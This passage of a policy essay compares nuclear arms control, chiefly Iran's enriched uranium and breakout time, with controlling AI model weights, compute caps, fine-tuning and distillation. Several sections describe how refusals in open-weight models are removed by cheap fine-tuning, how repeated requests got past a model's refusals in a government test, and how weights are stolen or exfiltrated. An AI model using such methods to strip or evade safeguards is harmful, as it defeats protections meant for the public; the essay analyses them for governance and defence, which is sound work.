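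Cryptographers can verify that data has been deleted, at least on a single machine. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed "proofs of secure erasure" in 2010 for small devices such as sensors. The inspector sends the device enough random numbers to fill its whole memory. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so the device can store them only by overwriting everything else. The inspector then asks for a short code that the device can calculate only if it has all the numbers. A correct code means the device had no room left for the old data.

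An inspector could also ask for some of the numbers back at random. To keep a 700-gigabyte model on a machine with 20 terabytes of memory, the owner would have to delete 3.5 percent of the random numbers. If the inspector then asks for 200 of the original numbers, chosen at random, the chance that the machine still has all of them is less than one in a thousand. The inspector must require quick answers so that the machine doesn't have time to fetch the missing numbers from somewhere else.

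Larger machines are harder to test. The inspector must know exactly how much memory there is, and storage drives contain spare capacity that is hidden from the user. When the engineering firm Amodo Design tried to provably wipe a rack of AI hardware, the job took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough space for over 140 copies of DeepSeek-V3. Designers could reduce this problem by keeping storage drives out of the racks.

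But even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the memory tested. The owner may already have copied the weights to another disk or sent them abroad, and inspecting the erased memory would not reveal this. Diluting enriched uranium doesn't have this weakness, because the same kilogram cannot also remain enriched in a warehouse.

Erasing the file would prove more if inspectors had watched it since the end of training and knew that no copy had left the building. They could use seals, cameras and limits on outgoing data to do this. A server that produces 10,000 tokens of text a second sends out about 3.5 gigabytes a day, so someone hiding pieces of a 700-gigabyte file in that traffic would need at least 200 days. A data centre with a thousand such servers sends out 700 gigabytes in about five hours, so inspectors there would also have to check what the traffic contained. They would be too late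 to rule out copies of a model that had already been on many machines or that its developer had published.

### A bomb design and a trained model

Sastry and colleagues contrast bomb designs with published weights, relying on a 2014 article by R. Scott Kemp, who studies nuclear proliferation at MIT. Libya shows that a design alone leaves nearly all the expensive work still to do. It bought a warhead design from A. Q. Khan's network, yet it was nowhere near a bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003, because it had hardly any working centrifuges and had made no enriched uranium itself. Its only highly enriched uranium was Soviet-supplied fuel for a research reactor.

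Publishing a model's weights removes most of the barrier created by the computing needed to train it. One H100 running at 30 percent of its rated speed would need more than 500 years to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, but anyone can download the finished model and run it on a single H100. For the person who downloads them, the weights are closer to a delivery of enriched uranium than to a bomb design. The published research on how to train such a model is the counterpart of the bomb design, because a reader would still need a cluster to use it.

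Kemp's article mainly argues that a determined country can develop simple centrifuges by itself with a fairly small team, so export controls matter less than governments assume. If he is right, centrifuge designs spread more easily than one would expect from bomb designs. But each country would still have to build its own machines and run them for months, because it could not download another country's uranium.

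### Running copies takes chips

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a copy of the weights has no effect until it runs on chips. A chip in use by one person is unavailable to others, even though many people can use the same weights, so governments could limit inference capacity.

DeepSeek reported that over one day in February 2025, it served its V3 and R1 models on an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. Those 1,800 or so chips produced 168 billion tokens, and each user received about 20 tokens a second. That is an average of nearly 100,000 conversations at once, or about 50 per chip. If a government left an operator 180 chips instead of 1,800, it could run only about 10,000 conversations at once.

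The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave 16 H100s unmonitored. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to load one copy of DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's efficiency, which a small operator probably couldn't match, they could handle about 800 conversations at a time.

Capping inference would constrain anyone who needs AI labour in bulk. A company that wanted to replace a whole research department, or a government that wanted to read everyone's mail, would need a great many copies of a model running at once. Other dangers require only a few copies. If a model could guide someone through making a pathogen, a single conversation might be enough, and no practical limit on chips would prevent it. By contrast, a bomb requires tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so a limit can be set below that amount and still allow research.

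The number of copies each chip can run also rises over time. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the price of inference falls by about 98 percent a year. Some of that must come from newer chips and lower profit margins, and it is unclear how much comes from using the same chips more efficiently. Even a tenfold gain in efficiency over several years would increase the 800 conversations on 16 chips to 8,000.

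A cap on inference limits chips and the hours they run, which the first and third rows of the comparison already cover. The Iran deal had a separate stockpile limit because a large stock of reactor fuel would have made the remaining centrifuges far more dangerous. Having the weights of a dangerous model likewise makes the remaining chips far more dangerous, but a cap on inference does not remove the weights.

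### Guarding the weights

Most leading American AI companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, lists this as one way to keep models from spreading. He also lists making weights harder to steal, limiting the release of powerful open-weight models, and making models run only on certain hardware.

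Tying a model to hardware would do the most to make its weights behave like a physical good. The developer would encrypt the weights, and only approved chips would hold the key, so a thief who copied the file could not run the model. Nvidia's data-centre chips already have some of the necessary features. But the protection has to hold on every approved chip for as long as the model is dangerous, because an attacker who extracts one readable copy from a single chip can share it with everyone.

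The best-documented leaks of model weights involved people who already had access. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In early 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of one of the French company's models. Theft by a hostile government would be harder to detect, and a government that succeeded would have no reason to announce it, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

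*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and gives real examples of most of them. It concludes that companies could not yet stop the most capable states and would need years of work and help from national security agencies to do so. Anthropic tightened its protection in May 2025, partly by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, the method described above. It said that the new standard was meant to stop criminals and similar attackers and did not cover sophisticated state attackers. A uranium thief, by contrast, gets only the material he can carry out.

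Carvao (2025) describes a US rule, announced by the Biden administration in January 2025, that would have required licences to export advanced chips and model weights and set strict security conditions for storing weights. Its weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, so one developer could have freed many other models from control by publishing the weights of a strong model. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

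Control over weights has since returned in a more limited form, as a condition for buying chips. Alexander notes that under the American rules of January 2026, chipmakers must certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of any model they train on the chips without informing the US government. Governments can withhold chips but not weights, so the condition uses access to chips to control what customers do with weights. But it depends on customers keeping their promise, and they can break it only after the chips have been delivered.

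### Stopping new releases

Publishing weights is the one way of spreading them that nobody can reverse. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that this sets open-weight models apart from ordinary open-source software. Nobody can recall the weights, and thousands of versions without their safety training are already in circulation. (Changing a published model is cheap, which is a problem in its own right.)

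In an open letter published in August, Microsoft (2026) agrees that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but it opposes a ban. It argues that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to find and fix weaknesses, and that many teams can examine an open model. It adds that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates a small number of points of failure.

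This is a reasonable case for publishing some models, and the danger of theft strengthens it, but publishing them means accepting that their weights can no longer be controlled. Whether a release helps defenders more than attackers depends on what the model can do, and a developer who misjudges this cannot take the model back.

According to Alexander, under Plan A the United States and China would no longer let large companies train new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search people's computers for existing ones. Alexander thinks the loss may be small, because the market might end open-weight releases anyway. The most recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and if the models of 2030 cost $10 billion, few companies will want to give them away.

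Plan A replaces open weights with open algorithms. A company could keep its weights but would have to publish the research behind them, so that any other company with the same compute could train a comparable model. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce about ten companies in three to six countries by 2035, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute. This would be like publishing the design and guarding the uranium, and the contrast between designs and weights suggests that this is the right choice. The published research would also help anyone training models in secret, but they would still need the chips.

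Alexander worries that a government could adopt the ban on open weights, which concentrates power, without the duty to publish research, which spreads it. He adds that most open-weight models are Chinese, so the ban would depend mainly on what Beijing does.

The nearest nuclear precedent is the proposed treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons, which governments have discussed since the 1990s. Most versions would stop new production but leave existing stocks alone. That would limit the number of bombs, because the stocks are finite and each bomb uses some of them. A ban on new open-weight models would also leave existing models in circulation, but any number of people can use those at once without depleting them. If the trend Alexander describes continued, published models in 2030 would be six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, and they would remain available permanently.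 The ban would still prevent anyone from publishing a much more capable model in, say, 2035, which is probably its main value.

### Uranium that inspectors have lost

Inspectors can lose track of physical stocks too. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors, who had been visiting Iranian sites almost every day. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates how much enriched uranium Iran had when the attacks began.

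| Enrichment level | Uranium on 13 June 2025 | Uranium-235, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

These figures cover uranium hexafluoride, and Iran had another 834.4 kg of enriched uranium in other forms. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 percent material, and the IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' records.

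Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. An agreement signed in Cairo that September was supposed to bring inspectors back, but Iran declared it void in November. In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. It asked for access, and Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month.

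The IAEA still cannot rule out that Iran has diverted the material, according to its latest report, dated 13 November 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as writing that it lost "continuity of knowledge" more than a year ago. This is the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and cameras that connects today's stock to the last one inspectors verified. Five days after the report, Grossi told reporters in Vienna that the agency did not know where the material was or what had happened to it, and that Iran now made the inspectors' return depend on a wider political agreement (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Iran's ambassador, quoted in Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, blames the attacks for the loss of continuity.

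So a cap in kilograms does little when nobody can weigh the uranium. But the IAEA's figures still put an upper limit on the danger. According to the table, the missing uranium hexafluoride contains at most about 650 kg of uranium-235, or 26 times the amount the IAEA uses for one bomb. The real number of bombs would be lower, since centrifuges leave some uranium-235 in the tails. The 60 percent material accounts for about ten bombs. If Iran gave some of the uranium to another country, it would have that much less.

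Inspectors could also recover much of the knowledge they have lost if Iran let them back in. They could weigh the cylinders and compare the total with the 440.9 kg. They would then know the size of any shortfall, although a large one would be hard to interpret because the bombing may have left some uranium under rubble. According to the IAEA (2025), however, they could not restore their count of Iran's centrifuges.

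No comparable limit exists for stolen weights. If a company lost track of one copy of a model for 18 months, nobody could say how many copies existed by the end. Finding the missing disk would not help, because copying a disk does not change its contents.

The upper limit for Iran also holds only if there has been no new production. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stock was still near Isfahan. An enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2025 is in the same area. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors have never been inside it, and the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains any uranium. If centrifuges are running there on natural uranium,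 Iran's stock is larger than the table shows.

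## Starting from an existing model

Iran's missing uranium is so worrying because Iran has already done nearly all the work of making it weapons-grade. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculates that the 440.9 kg at 60 percent took about 55,330 SWU to produce, and that enriching all of it to 90 percent would take only 564 more. At the commercial price of $188 per SWU, the work already done is worth about $10.4 million and the remaining work about $106,000. Iran's costs were surely different, but the ratio between the two amounts doesn't depend on the price.

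A trained model stores work in much the same way. Anyone with the weights can continue from where the original training ended, usually for a small fraction of its cost. This is the closest parallel between enrichment and AI. Developers continue training to improve their models, and other people do so to remove a model's safety training.

### Cheap training on top of expensive training

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model it made by training its earlier model, V3, to reason through problems. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that this further training cost $294,000, roughly 5 percent of the approximately $6 million spent on V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions other estimates for V3, from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, which would make the percentage smaller.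 In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 solved 39.2 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, and R1 solved 79.8 percent.

DeepSeek counts chip time at $2 an hour, so the $294,000 for R1 pays for about 147,000 chip-hours. At 30 percent of the chips' rated speed, that is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP, so R1 would have exceeded the limit, though not by much. The 16 H100s that the treaty leaves unmonitored could have done the same work in about a year.

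Other developers have made large gains with far less computing. Early in 2025, a group led by Niklas Muennighoff fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 worked problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the treaty's limit. The group also made the model reason for longer before answering, and it then solved 17 of the 30 problems from the same competition, up from 8. Thirty problems is a small test, and the examples prepared the model for that kind of question, so the result is weak evidence of its general ability.

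*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposes a common unit for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers estimate how much training compute the original design would have needed to match the improved model's performance, then divide that by the compute actually used in the original training. Most of the methods reviewed gave gains of more than fivefold, and fine-tuning typically cost less than one percent of the original training. Nearly all these methods date from 2022 and 2023. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after pre-training add about threefold a year.

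Finishing the enrichment of Iran's stock would take 564 SWU, which would add one percent to the work already in it and count for exactly one percent, whereas using one percent more compute after pre-training can improve an AI model as much as several times the original pre-training compute would.

Some further training takes a lot of compute, however. In March 2026 the American company Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, released Composer 2, which it had built from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the compute in the finished model came from Kimi. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Cursor would have added about 1.7 × 10²⁵. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer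 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, up from 47.9 for Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5. Those scores don't show how much the extra training improved Kimi.

| Model | Date | Further training | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff's version of Qwen | Early 2025 | About 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | From 8 to 17 of 30 competition problems |
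| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP ($294,000) | From 39.2 to 79.8 percent on the same competition |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | About 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | From 47.9 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against Cursor's previous model |

A limit of 10²³ FLOP would clearly stop a project like Composer 2 and would have no effect on one like Muennighoff's.

### Removing safeguards

The uranium-238 in reactor fuel keeps the fuel from exploding like a bomb, and only further enrichment can remove it. AI developers, by contrast, first train a model on an enormous body of text, which includes some dangerous knowledge, and then train it to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge remains in the weights, so someone who undoes the refusals doesn't need to add it.

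The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, $50 buys less than 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far too little to trigger any compute threshold.

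Sometimes no fine-tuning is needed. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model occasionally refused, but that repeating the request a few times got past the refusal.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls some of this work promising, but researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Techniques meant to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have often hidden it rather than removed it.

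A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training text, so the model never learns it. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, which withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge. This is the closest AI equivalent to keeping uranium at low enrichment, because an attacker has to supply what is missing. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them in a prompt, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of the leading models.

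### What happens to the starting material

Further enrichment uses up the uranium it starts from. Fortune (2025) reports that Iran held 274.8 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent in February 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) calculates that this would make 174 kg of weapons-grade uranium. The other 100 kg would leave the centrifuges as tails of about 8 percent uranium-235. Inspectors with access would have seen the 60 percent stock shrink if Iran had enriched it further.

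Fine-tuning leaves the original file as it was. Two months after Composer 2, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which also started from Kimi K2.5. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85 percent of the model's compute. Moonshot could meanwhile keep selling Kimi K2.5 and developing its successors. If 19 attempts to fine-tune a model fail, the developer has lost only some chip time and can begin the twentieth from the same weights.

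### No enrichment level for ability

Goldston could calculate the remaining 564 SWU because inspectors had recorded how much uranium Iran had and how enriched it was. No measurement of a model's weights shows how much more training the model would need to gain a dangerous ability.

The best substitute is to fine-tune the model for dangerous abilities and test the result. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They reported that it still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. Such evidence is useful but rare. *Open Technical Problems* identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

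But a test like this only shows what one team achieved with the methods it had. Alibaba had published the Qwen model about four months before Muennighoff's group showed that 1,000 examples and longer reasoning could double its score, and the published weights had not changed in the meantime. Researchers use the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what a developer measured and what the model can do with better methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists it among the poorly understood aspects of open-weight models. By contrast, an inspector who measures uranium at 3.67 percent today can be sure that nobody will later discover it was really 60 percent.

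Enrichment levels don't mark a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous either. Lyman (2025) points out in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment* that uranium at 60 percent is already usable in a weapon. Negotiators who treat 90 percent as the threshold may therefore underestimate the danger of a stock at 60 percent. Still, they know how enriched the stock is and can argue about where to set the threshold.

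### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation lets a developer gain some of a stronger model's ability without having its weights. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. Muennighoff's group did this on a small scale, using 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Companies also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

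Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, has no equivalent in uranium enrichment, because a country cannot enrich its own stock by studying someone else's. Guarding a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because the company that owns the model sells its answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

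A later report by the company gave much larger numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused at least seven companies and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million over the same period to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks to DeepSeek. Distillation may have grown that quickly, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

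Even the largest of these campaigns could have used little training compute. Suppose the 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, and Alibaba used all of them to train a version of Qwen 3.5 that uses 17 billion weights for each token. At the usual six operations per weight per token, a single pass through the text would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a third of what the treaty allows for further training. Runs of that size would need approval, but a regulator would see nothing unusual without knowing where the text came from.

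In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

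This evidence supports some claims better than others. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses and account data, and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. But its counts come from its own records, and it competes with the accused companies and supports export controls on chips for China. The agencies' advisory is the closest thing to outside confirmation, though their government also wants to stay ahead of China. Together, Anthropic's account and the advisory make it likely that large-scale distillation took place.

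The claim that distillation explains most of China's progress has much weaker support. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify its role in the country's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of that role because some exchanges also served other purposes. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as its own. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

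The next year may provide better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. But if they do, it will be hard to tell whether the stronger defences were the cause, because the United States has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

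Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. That is plausible for campaigns of 100 million exchanges, but much less so for a run like Muennighoff's, which used about seven hours of chip time in total.

### The floor under a cap

The Iran deal took effect only after Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, so Iran had little stored work left when the cap began. A cap on AI training would leave all the work stored in existing models in place. Anyone could keep using the best published model and improve it with whatever further training they could afford or hide. A limit on new training runs cannot reduce people's access to AI below what that model already provides.

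The height of the floor depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag on a different index by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so the floor would rise more slowly if Chinese developers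 stopped publishing weights. The models they have already released would remain available. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where the consequences of misuse are easier to see. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a lag of six to seven months, using Epoch AI's own cybersecurity index and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown again. Later that month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before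 users had received the fixes.

If governments stopped all new training and releases today, the public would still have roughly what the leading companies were selling three to seven months ago. People with no data centre would be a little further behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would not affect someone running such a model at home.

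The floor would also rise after the cap took effect, because people would find better ways to use and fine-tune existing models. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research to slow this, but researchers can test many fine-tuning methods with only a few chips.

A cap could still prevent anyone from training models far above the floor, which is its main purpose. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded came in April 2026, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI cautions that its lag estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers will match them. If a cap took effect before any open-weight model had a particular dangerous ability, and closed weights stayed secure, the floor might remain below that ability for years. If it took effect a few months after the release of an open-weight model with that ability, it would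 be too late to keep the floor below it.

Slow negotiations would therefore do more harm in AI than they did with Iran. During those talks, the interim agreement kept Iran from enriching uranium above 5 percent and required it to dilute or convert its 20 percent stock. Negotiators of an AI treaty could ask for an interim halt to new open-weight releases, but they could not undo earlier ones.

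## Breakout time for a bomb and for a model

The Iran deal's limits all lengthened breakout time. American negotiators had orders to raise it to a year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). To set a similar safety margin, designers of an AI cap would have to calculate how long a cheater would need to train a dangerous model.

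### The calculation for uranium

Breakout time depends on how much separative work it takes to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, how much of that work has already been done on the stockpile, and how much the centrifuges can do in a year.

Breakout time = (work needed − work stored) / work per year

The usual target is the IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. At 193 SWU per kilogram, producing that much takes about 5,360 SWU. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA deputy director-general, uses a round 5,000 SWU in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a March 2015 Washington Institute fact sheet. He reports that Iran's IR-1 centrifuges had each averaged 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, so 0.9 is a reasonable working figure.

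Under the deal, 5,060 IR-1s could do about 4,550 SWU a year. The permitted stockpile, about 200 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent, had taken about 950 SWU to make. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb would have taken another 4,410 SWU, or 11.6 months of work.

In late 2013, just before the interim agreement, Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges. It also had enough uranium enriched to about 3.67 percent for half a dozen bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Enriching enough of that stock for one bomb would have taken only about 1,920 SWU more.

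| | Late 2013 | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1s enriching uranium | 10,000 | 5,060 |
| Work per year | 9,000 SWU | 4,550 SWU |
| Work left for one bomb | 1,920 SWU | 4,410 SWU |
| Calculated breakout time | 2.6 months | 11.6 months |
| Published estimate | 2 to 3 months | about 12 months |

Negotiators could also have allowed Iran more material and fewer machines without changing the breakout time, as Defense One explains. By the formula, doubling the stockpile limit to 600 kg would have required cutting the working centrifuges from 5,060 to about 4,000.

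### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats the centrifuges as ready to make weapons-grade uranium at once. In 2013 Iran also had about 200 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 20 percent, nearly enough for one bomb. Enriching it to weapons grade would have taken little more than 500 SWU, or three weeks of work for 10,000 machines. IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* reports that the Institute for Science and International Security estimated 1.0 to 1.6 months for a breakout using all of Iran's near-20 percent stock. Estimates vary partly because analysts have to guess how quickly Iran could rearrange its cascades, how many machines would break and how much uranium it would waste.

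Stored centrifuges also take time to set up. Workers have to install, balance and spin up each one, and centrifuges tend to break if this is rushed. If Iran could have switched on all 19,000 of its machines on the day it left the deal, its breakout time would have been only about three months. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* reports that the Obama administration relied heavily on the set-up delay in judging that a one-year breakout time was achievable. The fastest annual pace the paper cites is 6,000 machines, between November 2012 and November 2013. At that pace, the formula gives a breakout time of about eight months.

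The output of each centrifuge is also uncertain. In 2014 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that IR-1s yielded less than 2 SWU in practice. He was probably counting by the weight of the gas, which would make the output about 1.3 SWU by the weight of the uranium. Another Washington Institute analysis concluded that the deal's one-year breakout time could in that case be seven or eight months.

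Even the 25 kg figure is a convention. It is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of uranium-235, defined as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", and it allows for losses in manufacturing. The agency's advisers proposed it in 1977 as a provisional guideline for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. People often call it the minimum for a bomb, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that it is not. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* notes that a designer who uses a lot of high explosive to compress the uranium can manage with somewhat less. If Iran had needed only 20 kg, its breakout time under the deal would have been about nine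 months.

All these corrections change the answer by months, and some of them offset each other. The formula also understates the time needed for a usable weapon, because it stops at enrichment. A country with enough weapons-grade uranium still has to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile. Former American officials have said this would take Iran about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put it at about two. These steps are easier to hide than enrichment, so outsiders would be less sure how far Iran had got.

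The formula also assumes that one bomb is the goal. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argues that one bomb's worth of uranium isn't a meaningful threshold in a real breakout. The Arms Control Association agrees that a single untested bomb has little value as a deterrent. Under the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed more than three years to produce enough material for three bombs.

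### The same calculation for AI

For a model, the formula becomes:

Time = (operations needed − operations stored) / (chips × speed × utilisation)

Suppose a cheater runs 100,000 H100s at 30 percent of their rated speed. They perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so they finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days.

Inspectors could estimate everything in the denominator. Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold and publish the chips' speeds. Utilisation is less certain, but its range is limited. If the cheater achieved 50 percent utilisation instead of 30 percent, the run would take 23 days.

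The work already done is harder to subtract for a model than for enriched uranium. A cheater can start from a published model, whose training took a known or estimable number of operations. But a little further training can improve a model as much as training it with several times the original compute would, so subtracting the published model's operations from the total needed would understate the cheater's head start.

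The main difficulty in calculating a model's breakout time is that nobody has found a number of operations at which a model becomes dangerous. The table shows the breakout time for 100,000 H100s at five possible thresholds.

| Operations a dangerous model takes | Time for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 9 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 4 days |
| 10²⁶ | 39 days |
| 10²⁷ | 13 months |
| 10²⁸ | 11 years |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' treaty and the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP that Belfield reports each give a definite breakout time, but it is only the time a cheater needs to reach a threshold that governments chose. The Iran estimates also started from a convention, but the physics of a chain reaction limited that convention to a narrow range, so a 20 percent error in the target changed the estimated breakout time by less than three months.

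The number of operations needed to train a model also falls as training methods improve. If it falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁸ operations today will take about 10²⁷ in two years, and the 11 years in the last row will fall to 14 months. By contrast, the IAEA still plans its inspections around the significant quantity its advisers proposed in 1977.

AI also has no counterpart to the year or two it takes to make a weapon. A country that stopped enriching once it had 28 kg of weapons-grade gas would still have no bomb, and other governments would have some time left to act. A developer can run a model on the chips that trained it soon after training ends.

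### Is there a finishing line at all?

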